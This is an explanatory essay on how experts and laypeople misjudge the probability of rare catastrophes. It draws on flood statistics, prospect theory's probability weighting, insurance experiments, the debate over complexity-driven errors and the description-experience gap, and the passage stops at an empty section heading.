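# Do Experts Overestimate or Underestimate Very Unlikely Catastrophes?

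## Two ways to misjudge a rare catastrophe

Governments, insurers and researchers often ask experts to estimate the probability of disasters that have rarely or never happened. Examples include a flood over the top of a levee, the collapse of a banking system, a pandemic that kills tens of millions of people and, more recently, a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI). The experts usually give a small number, such as 1% a year or 5% over a century. These numbers are hard to check because the events are so rare, and people have long disagreed about whether the estimates tend to be too high or too low.

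People in general have a reputation for exaggerating small risks, because of one body of research. In *The Psychology of Tail Events*, the finance economist Nicholas Barberis (2013) summarized the main finding, which is roughly that people tend to overestimate the probability of a rare, high-impact event when researchers ask them for it. Some of the best evidence comes from a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues, which found that people overestimate the frequency of rare causes of death. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, likewise start from the observation that judgements and decisions are influenced too much by improbable extreme events that come to mind easily, such as terrorism.

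Experts have the opposite reputation, for underestimating such risks. Barberis notes that before the American financial crisis of 2008, most people appeared to think a meltdown that severe was highly improbable. Nassim Taleb's bestseller *The Black Swan* (2007) argued more generally that people underestimate the probability of extreme events. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. An opinion piece on Common Dreams (2011) claimed that experts in both finance and nuclear power had assured the public that new technology had all but removed the risk of catastrophe.

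These two reputations conflict less than they seem to. The first rests largely on ordinary people's estimates for hazards with good statistics, which researchers can use to check the answers. The second rests on specialists' judgments about events with little or no record, and its examples are all disasters that happened, because people don't write opinion pieces about reactors that experts thought safe and that stayed safe. People who say that someone "underestimated the risk" may also mean different things. They may mean that the person believed too low a probability, failed to take a precaution, or planned for too small a disaster.

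### An engineer, a homeowner and a planner

Suppose an engineer reports that the river running through a town has a 1% chance each year of rising above a certain line. A homeowner whose house stands below the line has no flood insurance. A planner, whose job is to name the worst flood that the emergency services should prepare for, names one that would cover half the town. Only the engineer has stated a probability. The other two may well agree with it, even though the homeowner seems to take the danger less seriously than the engineer does and the planner seems to take it more seriously.

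*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes two common ways to understand that 1%. A probability can be a frequency, taken from how often something has happened, or a degree of belief, meaning how confident a person is that something will happen, given what they know. An engineer with a century of river measurements can use the frequency, but most catastrophes have no such record. Of the 66 sources on threats to civilisation or human survival that Beard and colleagues reviewed, 45% relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source on AI.

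Degree of belief is therefore the meaning of probability that fits all the cases. An expert overestimates a risk by stating a higher probability than the evidence warrants, and underestimates it by stating a lower one. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so events that a well-calibrated expert gives a 1% probability happen 1% of the time. Tail risk is the chance of an outcome at the far end of the possible range. For a river, those outcomes are the few yearly peaks that are far higher than the rest.

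The US federal government, not the engineer, chose the 1%-a-year flood as the basis for its flood insurance programme. It did so in the 1960s because this seemed a fair balance between protecting the public and regulating too strictly, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS) in *100-Year Flood* (2010). Engineers then estimate how high such a flood would reach, in the studies that the Federal Emergency Management Agency describes in *What Are Flood Maps?* The engineer is given the probability, so any error is in the flood's size. For the Big Piney River in Missouri, USGS put the 1% flood at 44,300 cubic feet per second, with 90% confidence that the true figure lay between 36,600 and 56,400. If the true figure is near the top of that range, a flow of 44,300 has a yearly chance above 1%, and an engineer who gave it 1% has underestimated that chance.

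We can conclude much less from the homeowner's lack of insurance. Botzen, Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan (2015), in *Divergence between individual perceptions and objective indicators of tail risks*, surveyed more than 1,000 homeowners in New York City's floodplains six months after Hurricane Sandy struck in October 2012. Only 20% of households in the area that Sandy flooded had flood insurance at the time. Yet when Botzen and colleagues compared each owner's estimate with a model built on 549 simulated storms, 51% had put the yearly probability of a flood too high and only 25% too low. (They counted an answer as correct if it fell within 50% of the model's figure.) Even so, 28% thought the chance of a flood was too low to be concerned about, and 47% underestimated what a flood would cost them.

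The insurance figure dates from the storm, but the survey measured beliefs half a year later, and Botzen and colleagues suspect that Sandy had raised the estimates. The survey therefore can't establish that New Yorkers went uninsured while overestimating the probability, but it does show that the same person can give a high estimate of the probability and a low estimate of the damage.

Whether an estimate is too high depends on which risk figure it is compared with. In the zone where FEMA's maps imply a 0.2% yearly chance of flooding, 44% of the owners expected floods more often than once in 100 years. Their estimates were far too high by the map, but many were right by the storm model, which gave the surveyed homes in that zone an average yearly chance of about 1.6%.

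Some owners may also skip insurance without misjudging the risk. The Richmond Fed economist Toan Phan (2026), in *When the Mortgage Becomes the Backup Plan*, points out that an owner with a large mortgage can default after a flood and leave the lender with most of the loss. Only about 0.5% of mortgage holders outside the official high-risk zones have flood cover, and owners who owe more relative to the value of their house are less likely to have it. Amornsiripanitch, Biswas and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring flood underinsurance in the USA*, looked at American houses for which a full policy would cost no more than the expected yearly flood loss, and found 88% of them underinsured. The shortfall was smaller where more residents expected global warming to harm them personally, which suggests that beliefs matter too, though this is only a correlation. Any one owner without a policy may have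 misjudged the risk, be relying on the option to default, or both.

British planners work with what the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) calls a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. For river flooding, they assume an event lasting two weeks in a large urban area, with essential services such as electricity out for several weeks. The UK government's *Health security risk assessment* (2025) states that such scenarios are not predictions of what is most likely. Planners judge likelihood separately, over the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, and assign it to one of five bands. A flood with a 1% chance each year has a 4.9% chance of occurring within five years, so it would fall at the top of the 1 to 5% band.

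People have described Fukushima in both of these ways. *Fukushima, risk, and probability* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2011) accepts that a tsunami was extremely unlikely to seriously damage the plant, but argues that planners should have considered the worst case as well. On that account, the engineers may have judged the probability correctly but made a poor decision. Synolakis and Kânoğlu instead argue in *The Fukushima accident was preventable* that experts had grossly underestimated the magnitude of the earthquake that the region's tsunami protection had to allow for. If they are right, the low probability estimate resulted from that mistake, and more attention to worst cases would have helped only if somebody had proposed a bigger one.

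### Belief and weight

Barberis describes two steps in dealing with a rare event: a person first judges how likely it is, then makes a decision based on that judgement. Suppose the true probability is 0.001. A person who judges it to be 0.002 overestimates it, which is an error of belief. If the person then acts as if the probability were higher than 0.002, they overweight it, which is a feature of choice. Underweighting means acting as if the event were less likely than one believes it to be.

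The cleanest evidence for overweighting comes from experiments in which researchers state the odds, so false beliefs about the odds can't explain people's choices. People typically prefer a 0.001 chance of winning $5,000 to a certain $5, and they also prefer paying $5 to facing a 0.001 chance of losing $5,000, even though the certain amount equals the gamble's average outcome in both cases. Prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, explains both preferences with a weighting function, a curve that turns stated probabilities into the weight they carry in a decision. Barberis warns that many people mistake this curve for a description of false beliefs. The difference matters because overestimation is a mistake, and it is less clear that overweighting is one. A homeowner who believes the engineer's 1% and still pays far more than the expected loss for insurance may simply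 dread losing the house.

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether someone is overweighting a small chance or overestimating it. Someone who picks a home insurance policy with a low deductible may be doing either. Barberis concedes that beliefs could also explain all the financial, insurance and gambling behaviour he attributes to weighting, and that reliable data on beliefs are hard to find. This is one reason to prefer an expert's stated probability to their recommendation. A regulator who demands a higher sea wall may think a huge wave is likely, or may think it is very unlikely but that the damage would be intolerable.

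### What a 1% flood does over 30 years

Most people call a flood with a 1% chance of happening in any given year a "100-year flood". The 100 is the return period, which is one divided by the yearly probability. Hydrologists dislike the name, which suggests that these floods follow a schedule, when in fact they come at irregular intervals. USGS explains that one would expect about ten such floods in 1,000 years of records, with some 15 or fewer years apart and others 150 or more. On the Embarras River in Illinois, the gaps between floods of the size expected once every ten years on average have ranged from 4 to 28 years. A rare flood also doesn't make another one soon afterward any less likely, according to the agency's web page *100 year flood*.

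The arithmetic for longer periods is short. If the chance of a flood is 1% in any year, the chance of no flood that year is 0.99. If each year is independent of the others, the chance of 30 years without a flood is 0.99 multiplied by itself 30 times, or 0.99^30, which is about 0.74. The chance of at least one flood in 30 years is what remains:

1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 0.26

So the homeowner with a 30-year mortgage has a 26% chance of at least one 100-year flood before paying it off. Over 100 years the chance is 63%, so more than a third of centuries would pass without one.

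| Yearly probability | Return period | At least one flood in 30 years | No flood in 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2% | 500 years | 6% | 98% |
| 1% | 100 years | 26% | 90% |
| 2% | 50 years | 45% | 82% |
| 5% | 20 years | 79% | 60% |
| 10% | 10 years | 96% | 35% |

A 1% chance each year is equivalent to a 26% chance over 30 years, though the two sound different, so an expert's number means little unless one knows the period it covers. The conversion assumes that the yearly chance stays constant, which may not be true of real rivers. Dams have reduced floods on the Green River in Washington State, and urban development has increased them on Boneyard Creek in Illinois.

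Suppose now that the flood comes the year after the engineer's report. A 1% event has to happen some time, so the flood doesn't prove the engineer wrong, although residents will say it does. It counts against the engineer's estimate only to the extent that another estimate made it more likely. Say a rival had put the yearly chance at 5%, and a resident had thought the two estimates equally credible. The flood was five times as likely under the rival's estimate, so the resident's confidence in the engineer's should drop from 50% to about 17%. A resident who had started out 95% sure of the engineer's estimate, perhaps because of a long river record, should still be about 79% sure.

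A quiet decade is weaker evidence. It is 90% likely if the engineer is right and 60% likely if the rival is, so the undecided resident should move only from 50% to 60% in the engineer's favour. Even if the true yearly chance of a flood were 10%, a decade would pass without one about a third of the time, so residents have little reason to conclude from a dry decade that the danger was exaggerated.

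It also matters how many places people are watching. USGS measures rivers at more than 7,500 gauges across the United States. If the yearly chance at each is 1%, around 75 of them should record a 100-year flood in an average year, and a reader of the national news could easily conclude that the engineers are always wrong. A fair test would compare all the predictions with all the outcomes, and would need a great many of both when the probabilities are small.

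### Who counts as an expert

The word "expert" covers people with quite different skills. Domain specialists, such as seismologists, virologists and AI researchers, know the hazard. Modellers build the calculations that turn data into a probability, such as the storm simulations for New York, and may know the mathematics of extremes better than the hazard itself. Insurers, traders and other professional risk-takers put money behind their judgements, so they learn of their errors sooner, at least for events that happen often enough. Trained forecasters are skilled at putting numbers on uncertain questions but may know little about the particular hazard. They include the superforecasters, generalists whom researchers picked for their record of accurate short-range forecasts.

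Official panels often mix these groups. Specialists in government and panels from industry, local bodies, charities and academia review the risks for the British register. A single figure from such a process may hide a disagreement between people who know the subject and people who know how to forecast. Beard and colleagues report that a few hours of basic training is enough to teach most people to state their uncertainty reliably. They also report that few researchers who have published personal estimates of existential risk mention having had such training.

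To judge whether an expert's estimate is more likely too high or too low, a reader can first ask whether it is a belief, or a precaution or worst case expressed as a percentage. If it is a belief, the next step is to check how the expert learned about the hazard, since people who have lived through one tend to err differently from people who have only read about it. The wording of the question comes next, because it can change a small probability a great deal before the expert considers any evidence. The reader can then compare such estimates with what happened in floods, earthquakes, financial crashes and pandemics, and allow for faulty models and for the way some experts and disasters get most of the attention. Estimates of AI catastrophe need the same checks but have no comparable record, so they are best considered after the other hazards, once it is clear which errors are common.

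## Separating what an expert believes from how the expert acts

The common claim that people "overweight small probabilities" comes from the weighting function that Kahneman and Tversky introduced in *Prospect theory* (1979). The details of that function show why the claim doesn't justify lowering an expert's probability estimate.

### How the weighting function works

In the classical theory of choice, a gamble is worth the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability. Prospect theory counts outcomes as gains and losses from where a person stands now, and it replaces each probability p with a decision weight w(p). Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the formula that most later work uses:

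w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The number γ sets how far the curve bends. If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. If γ is somewhat below 1, the curve is steep near 0, flat in the middle and steep again near 1, so small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. The proposed reason is that people are most sensitive to changes in probability near 0 and 1. For example, a rise from 0% to 10% in the chance of winning a prize matters more to them than a rise from 30% to 40%.

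To estimate γ, Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford who had no special training in decision theory. A computer showed each student a gamble and seven sure amounts of money, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A second list, with more closely spaced amounts, then narrowed down the sure amount the student found as good as the gamble. The median student treated a 5% chance of winning $100 as worth $14, and a 5% chance of losing $100 as being as bad as a sure loss of $8. The average outcomes of these gambles are a $5 gain and a $5 loss. The median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

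With γ at 0.69, a 1% chance of a loss carries a weight of about 4.0%. Here p^γ is 0.01^0.69, or about 0.042, and (1 − p)^γ is 0.99^0.69, or about 0.993. Their sum, 1.035, raised to the power 1/0.69 is 1.051, and 0.042 divided by 1.051 is about 0.040. The same steps with γ at 0.61 give a weight of 5.5% for a 1% chance of a gain.

The weight alone doesn't determine what someone would pay for insurance, which also depends on how the pain of a loss grows with its size. Suppose a flood would cost the homeowner below the engineer's 1% line $100,000, so that the expected loss is $1,000 a year. If pain grew in proportion to the loss, a weight of 4.0% would make the homeowner willing to pay about $4,000 a year for full cover. For the median student, it grew a little more slowly (as the loss to the power 0.88), which lowers the premium to about $2,550. A homeowner who paid this much would have fully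 accepted the engineer's 1%, but an observer who inferred the homeowner's belief from the premium would put it at around 2.5%.

### Why the curve says little about extreme tails

No gamble in the 1992 experiment had a probability below 1%, and only two of the loss gambles went that low. The median student would accept a sure loss of $3 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $200, and a sure loss of $14 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $400. These amounts are 1.5 and 3.5 times the expected loss. So the data were rough even at 1%, and Tversky and Kahneman claimed a reasonably good fit only for probabilities between 5% and 95%.

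Below that range, the answer depends on the formula. In 1998 the economist Drazen Prelec proposed another curve, w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α). With α = 0.65, it nearly matches the 1992 loss curve at the probabilities found in ordinary gambles, but the two diverge at smaller probabilities.

| Stated probability | Weight, 1992 loss curve | Multiple of the probability | Weight, Prelec's curve | Multiple of the probability |
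| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 45% | 0.9 | 45% | 0.9 |
| 10% | 17% | 1.7 | 18% | 1.8 |
| 1% | 4.0% | 4.0 | 6.7% | 6.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.84% | 8.4 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 0.01% | 0.17% | 17 | 1.4% | 145 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0072% | 72 | 0.40% | about 4,000 |

Near zero, the denominator of the 1992 formula is almost exactly 1, so w(p) is close to p^0.69, and each tenfold fall in the probability roughly doubles the overweighting. Prelec's curve falls more slowly than any fixed power of p, so its overweighting grows much faster. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million has an expected loss of $1. If people valued money in proportion to its amount, they would pay about $72 to remove that risk under the 1992 formula and about $4,000 under Prelec's. We can't tell from choices at 10% and 50% which is closer, so any specific estimate of how much people overweight one-in-a-million risks depends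 mostly on the choice of formula.

Both formulas also give every possible event some weight, but people often give a remote one none. Kahneman and Tversky warned in 1979 that people either ignore highly unlikely events or overweight them. They repeated the warning in their 1992 paper, writing that very small probabilities can be "either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether".

### Some people ignore a small risk and others overpay

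Insurance experiments have found both reactions at the same probability. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had people bid real money for insurance against a $4 loss, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. The average bid was close to the expected loss at every probability except 1%. There the expected loss was 4 cents, and the bids split between people who bid nothing and people who bid far more than that.

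The split persisted when McClelland and colleagues raised the loss to $40 and ran the 1% gamble for 50 rounds, which suggests that neither the tiny sum nor inexperience explains it. An average of these bids would describe hardly anybody. It might be above the fair price and make it look as if everyone moderately overweighted the risk, when one group was paying many times too much and the other had dismissed the risk.

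The split also appears with more money at stake and smaller probabilities. In the experiment that *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes, many people didn't want to pay anything for insurance, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. Some participants got exact probabilities and some got ambiguous ones. With ambiguous odds, fewer people refused to pay and the rest offered more. This matters for catastrophes, since an expert's estimate of one usually comes with a lot of ambiguity. Two officials could agree on a best guess of one in 1,000, and the one who thought the figure shakier might want to spend more. (Ambiguity may also have raised what the participants believed the odds to be, in which case this isn't purely a matter of weight.)

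*Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), an early set of laboratory studies, found that people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. One of its two explanations was that people refuse to protect themselves against any loss whose probability is below a certain threshold, which could account for those who pay nothing for insurance. *Neglecting Disaster* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2004) offered a reason why sensible people might have such a threshold. Finding out the true probability of a rare event takes time and effort, which may not be worthwhile if the event seems remote enough.

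On that account, the person who ignores the flood doesn't hold a false belief about it, and may never have estimated its probability. An expert has usually done the work of finding out, at least in their own field, so this explanation fits experts less well than homeowners. The simple threshold could apply to anyone. A minister who does nothing about a risk of one in 10,000 may fully accept the figure and treat any risk that small as zero for practical purposes.

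### Judging first and weighting second

Most catastrophes don't come with stated odds, so people have to judge the probability before they can weight it. *Nonlinear Decision Weights in Choice Under Uncertainty* models these steps as two stages, with the weighting function applied to the judged probability. In this model, distortion can enter at either stage.

Researchers can test the model by trying to predict how a person will bet on an event from the probability the person gives it and how the person chooses when the odds are stated. *A Belief-Based Account of Decision under Uncertainty* explains bets in terms of these two factors. In one of its studies, people valued bets on the 1995 professional basketball playoffs and separately judged the probabilities of the results they were betting on.

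The two stages can produce opposite errors. Suppose the evidence warrants a probability of 1% for some disaster and an expert judges it to be 0.5%. If the expert then chooses as the 1992 loss curve describes, the 0.5% carries a weight of 2.5%. The expert will call for precautions that suit a risk two and a half times the one the evidence warrants, and critics will accuse the expert of exaggerating the danger, even though the expert underestimated it.

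When a researcher asks for a probability and writes down the answer, the process stops after the first stage, so the weighting function is never applied. A reader who ran the loss curve backwards to "correct" an expert's 5% would get about 1.4%, but would be correcting for an error the expert had no occasion to make. The 5% may still be badly wrong, though the error would have to come from how the expert formed the belief or how the researcher asked for it.

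This holds only for numbers that people state as beliefs. A probability inferred from insurance premiums, bets or market prices reflects both stages, as well as the parties' general attitudes to risk. An expert who wants ministers to act may also state a somewhat higher number because of the decision that depends on it, which mixes the second stage into the first. It helps to ask such an expert separately for a probability and a recommendation.

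Giving people the probabilities removes the first stage, but they can still make poor decisions. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) reports experiments with 2,072 participants in all. In the first, 783 members of the American public played the director of an organisation that tries to prevent human extinction. Each trial presented three independent catastrophes, with the probability of each and the amount by which spending would reduce it. Participants had to divide $100 million among the three to minimise the chance that any of them happened.

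Humanity has to survive every one of the catastrophes, so the chances of surviving each one multiply, and reducing the worst risk is more urgent than it looks. Suppose the chance of surviving one threat is 4% and the chance of surviving another is 40%. Raising the first to 9% gives an overall chance of 0.09 × 0.40, or 3.6%. Raising the second to 80%, an improvement eight times as large, gives only 0.04 × 0.80, or 3.2%. Participants spent more where money reduced risk more, but they spread the budget too evenly and gave too little to the threats that humanity was least likely to survive.

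This looks like a difficulty with risks that multiply. False beliefs about the odds can't explain it, because Elga and colleagues provided the odds. Nor can overweighting small chances, since the stated risks ran from slight to nearly certain. Someone could therefore have excellent estimates of the odds of several catastrophes and still recommend a poor way of dividing money between them.

### What professionals do

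The students in the 1992 experiment were not experts on risk. Professional options traders, who price uncertain outcomes for a living, behaved differently. Fox, Rogers and Tversky (1996), in *Options Traders Exhibit Subadditive Decision Weights*, asked traders to price two kinds of gamble. When the odds were stated, the traders' prices matched the gamble's expected value, which means their weighting function was a straight line.

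When the payoff depended on the future values of stocks, the traders had to judge the probabilities themselves, and the familiar distortion returned. An event moved their prices more if it turned an impossibility into a possibility, or a possibility into a certainty, than if it only made a possible outcome more likely. Fox and colleagues attributed this to the traders' subadditive probability judgments, meaning that the probabilities they gave to the separate parts of an event added up to more than the probability they gave to the whole event.

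So these traders estimated odds poorly but had no trouble using odds they were given. This is roughly the reverse of the popular version of prospect theory, in which people know the odds and overreact to them. It also means that experience with odds doesn't guarantee good estimates of them. But option traders routinely calculate expected values, and a virologist or seismologist may not.

Other professionals look more like the students. Tversky and Kahneman gave 156 money managers two choices about the next day's move in the Dow Jones share index:

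- In the first, they could have $25,000 whatever happened. The alternative also paid $25,000 if the index rose by less than 30 points or fell, but paid nothing if it rose by 30 to 35 points and $75,000 if it rose by more.
- The second choice was the same, except that neither option paid anything if the index rose by less than 30 points or fell.

The second choice only removes a payment that both options shared, so it shouldn't affect which one a person prefers. Yet 68% of the managers took the safe option in the first choice and 77% took the riskier one in the second, with 53% switching from safe to riskier. Of 98 Stanford students who faced a similar pair of choices about a football game, 46% made the same switch.

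Nobody told the managers the odds of each move in the index, so this test can't show whether the inconsistency came from their beliefs about the odds or from how they weighted them. Tversky and Kahneman cite a study of experienced oil executives that used large but hypothetical sums and found the same general pattern as in the students, including caution about unlikely losses. The evidence on professionals is thin and doesn't support a single rule for all of them. Those who work with explicit odds every day may weight them correctly even if others in equally serious jobs don't.

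### Preference, noise or confusion

Whether a reader should follow an expert's cautious recommendation depends partly on why people overweight small chances. If people care more about remote disasters than the odds imply, the caution reflects a value that others may share. If the extra weight comes from confusion, they would probably want to correct it. Researchers have recently run a series of experiments to find out which explanation is right.

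Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, argued that probability weighting comes from noise in people's thinking. After people valued a lottery, the researchers asked how sure they were that their true valuation was within a dollar or so of their answer. People were less than fully sure in more than 80% of these decisions, and the less sure they were, the flatter their weighting curve. The median decision that people felt completely sure about showed essentially no probability weighting.

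The proposed mechanism is that people who find a problem hard start from some middling value and move only part of the way towards the right answer. As a crude illustration, suppose someone gives 90% weight to the stated odds and 10% to a default of 50%. A stated 1% then counts as 5.9%, and a stated 99% counts as 94.1%. That gives too much weight to small chances and too little to large ones, with no special feeling about risk. (A mixture this simple would also turn one in a million into 5%, so it can't be trusted in the far tail any more than the other formulas can.)

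If the mechanism is right, harder problems should produce more distortion. When Enke and Graeber made the lotteries harder, for example by displaying the probabilities as algebraic expressions, the curve became flatter. A fixed taste for or against long shots wouldn't depend on how the odds are displayed. Enke and Graeber also found the same pull towards the middle in people's stated beliefs, so noise can affect experts' estimates as well as their choices. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation* (2025) develops the idea into a full model, in which the mind stores a probability imprecisely and then makes the best use it can of the imprecise copy.

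Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, compared lotteries with versions of the same tasks that carried no risk. Subjects saw 100 boxes, of which, for example, 10 contained $25 and 90 contained nothing. In the lottery version, a subject received the contents of one randomly chosen box. In the "mirror" version, the subject received the average of all the boxes, here $2.50 for certain, so there was no sensible reason to value it at any other amount. But subjects overvalued and undervalued the mirrors in the same pattern as the lotteries, and those who made larger errors on the mirrors also departed further from expected value on the lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of what economists had taken for attitudes to risk is error caused by complexity.

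Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu immediately challenged the result in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*. They reanalysed the data and argued that the experiment had confused people. Simonsohn reported on the blog Data Colada that 75% of the subjects got at least one comprehension question wrong. For the other 25%, the median valuation of a mirror was its expected value, while their valuations of lotteries still followed prospect theory. About 21% of all subjects gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

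Careless answers can also produce a pattern that looks like the weighting curve. The correct price of a 10% chance of $25 is $2.50, near the bottom of the scale, so someone who answers at random will usually price it too high. They will usually price a 90% chance too low. To avoid this problem, George Wu ran an experiment in which people simply chose between two options, so random answers would only produce a 50:50 split. According to Data Colada, people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones when the options were lotteries, but not when they were mirrors.

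Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the comprehension questions were meant to teach the rules, and that subjects' error rates fell sharply as they went through them. Among the subjects who made no errors, the average valuation of the mirrors still deviated in the direction prospect theory describes, and subjects' mirror errors were still strongly linked to their lottery errors.

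Both sides can be right about these numbers. Many of the careful subjects priced the mirrors correctly, but those who didn't tended to err in the same direction, so complexity alone seems able to produce the pattern. It is harder to believe that complexity explains the whole pattern, because most of the subjects who understood the task best priced the mirrors correctly and still treated the lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

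A larger study has since strengthened the case against the complexity account. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) collected 74,000 decisions from more than 4,000 subjects and compared risky choices with riskless ones that resembled them. They looked at two well-known habits, caution over small sums and the common ratio effect, in which people switch to the riskier of two gambles when the chance of winning each shrinks in the same proportion. Both habits were robust in the risky choices but largely faded in the riskless ones once the researchers made the absence of risk obvious or excluded the subjects who missed it.

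Bernheim and colleagues also questioned what people mean when they report being unsure of a decision. Their subjects most often said they were unsure because they couldn't know what they would receive, which is true of any lottery. Enke and Graeber responded in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"* (2026) with a follow-up survey of 206 people. In 74% of the cases where this was the main reason, people said that not knowing the outcome made it hard to tell which option was best for them. Enke and Graeber now suggest a middle position, that the distortions reflect imperfect information rather than plain mistakes or unusual tastes.

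The weighting function may need replacing. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) mapped choices across a wide range of gambles and found regularities that no prominent model explains.

Little of this work bears directly on catastrophes. The smallest chance in Oprea's lotteries was 10%, and the habits Bernheim and colleagues studied don't involve tiny probabilities. When an expert calls for heavy spending against a risk they put at one in 10,000, we can't tell from these experiments whether the call comes from a considered dread of the outcome or from trouble thinking about so small a number.

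## Asking what the expert has learned from

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers told people the odds. Specialists often have to learn the odds of a disaster for themselves, partly from statistics and partly from years of work. This difference can matter because people choose as if rare events mattered more when they are told the odds than when they learn them from their own trials. Psychologists call this the description-experience gap.

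### Learning the odds by pressing buttons

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 Israeli students choices between pairs of options in one of the first studies of the gap, *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). Half the students read the possible outcomes and their odds on a screen. The others saw two buttons, which they could press for free as often as they liked, and each press showed one random outcome. When they felt ready, they chose one button to play for real money.

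One choice was a little like a decision about a disaster. The safe option lost 3 points for certain, while the risky one had a 10% chance of losing 32 points and otherwise losing nothing, which made it slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the risky option, compared with 72% of those who had pressed the buttons. The pattern reversed when the choice was between a sure 3 points and a 10% chance of winning 32. Then 48% of the readers gambled, but only 20% of the button-pressers did. Over all six choices, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

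Later studies found a smaller gap. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people and found an average gap of 9.7 or 13.4 points, depending on the measure used. The gap was about 20 points when people chose between a safe option and a risky one, but only about 7 when both options were risky, partly because each risky option may contain a rare event and the effects can cancel out. Many real decisions about disasters are choices between two risky options. A government that closes a nuclear plant, for example, takes on the risks of whatever replaces it.

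"Rare" in this research usually means a probability of 20% or less, and the rarest event in the 2004 study had a probability of 2.5%. The gap grew as events became rarer, at least in choices with a safe option, but these data don't show how large it would be at one in 10,000.

### Why experience plays down rare events

The main cause is small samples. The typical student in the 2004 study pressed the two buttons about 15 times in total. Small samples tend to contain too few rare events, even when the sampling is unbiased. Suppose 1,000 people each press a button 20 times, and each press has a 10% chance of a big loss. On average, they should see two losses each. Hertwig and colleagues calculate that 285 of them will see exactly two, 323 will see more, and 392 will see one or none.

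In the experiment, 78% of students saw the rare event less often than expected from its odds. This made a large difference to their choices. In the choice with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who had seen the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who had seen it at least as often as expected. In 36% of cases in the larger pool of studies, people stopped before they had seen every possible outcome.

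A second possible cause is recency, the tendency to give recent results more weight than older ones. The last few results a person saw are unlikely to include a rare event. In the 2004 study, the second half of a student's presses predicted 75% of final choices and the first half only 59%. But Wulff and colleagues found this effect only when people decided when to stop pressing, not when the experimenter fixed the number of presses. The effect may therefore arise because people stop once a run of results has convinced them. Specialists don't usually end their careers for that reason, so recency may affect them less than the students.

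Bad experiences can have the opposite effect. Hertwig and Wulff's *A Description–Experience Framework of the Dynamic Response to Risk* describes the "hot-stove effect", named after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoided cold ones too. Someone who gets a bad result early may avoid the option afterwards and never learn that it is usually safe, while someone who starts with good luck carries on and has the chance to find out that the danger was greater than it seemed. This affects experts differently depending on whether they can avoid the risk. A bank can leave a market where it has lost heavily, but a seismologist can't avoid earthquakes. Where people can't avoid the risk, the caution may wear off. Drivers, for example, are less likely to speed in the two months after a severe collision, but return to their old habits as they complete more safe journeys.

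### A 30-year career and a 1-in-200-year flood

A specialist's career is also a small sample. Suppose a river has a 1-in-200 chance each year of a flood of a certain size, independent of other years, and a specialist watches the river for 30 years. The chance of never seeing such a flood is 0.995^30, or about 86%. If 1,000 specialists each watch a different river with the same odds, about 860 will see no such flood, 130 will see one, and 10 will see two or more.

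Together, the 1,000 specialists will see about 150 floods in 30,000 years of watching, which matches the true rate of one in 200. No individual's record can match it, because a specialist would have to see 0.15 of a flood in 30 years. For 860 of them the observed rate is zero, and for the 130 who saw one flood it is 1 in 30, nearly seven times the true rate.

| True yearly chance | Specialists who see no event in 30 years | How far a rate of 1 in 30 exceeds the truth |
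| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 50 | 55% | 1.7 times |
| 1 in 200 | 86% | 6.7 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97% | 33 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.7% | 333 times |

If all the specialists reported the rates they had seen, the median answer would be zero and the mean would be correct. Many surveys publish only the median to limit the influence of extreme answers, and in this case such a survey would badly understate the risk.

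Real specialists rarely report zero, because they bring other knowledge to the question. Their estimate after a career without a flood therefore depends on what they believed at the start. Someone who began by treating every yearly chance from 0% to 100% as equally plausible should estimate the chance at (floods seen + 1) / (years watched + 2). After 30 years without a flood, that is 1 in 32, more than six times the true chance. So a career without a flood lowers a specialist's estimate, but the estimate can still be too high.

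Thirty quiet years shouldn't lower the estimate by much. Like the quiet decade in the earlier flood example, they are weak evidence about a rare event, and it would be a mistake to feel that they settle the matter.

Consulting more specialists helps only if they have watched different things. If all 1,000 had watched the same river, they would share a single 30-year sample, and there would be an 86% chance that none had seen the flood. They might then agree because they had all had the same luck. Pandemics and worldwide financial crises are more like the single river than the 1,000 rivers.

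### How much of the gap is left when the sample is fair

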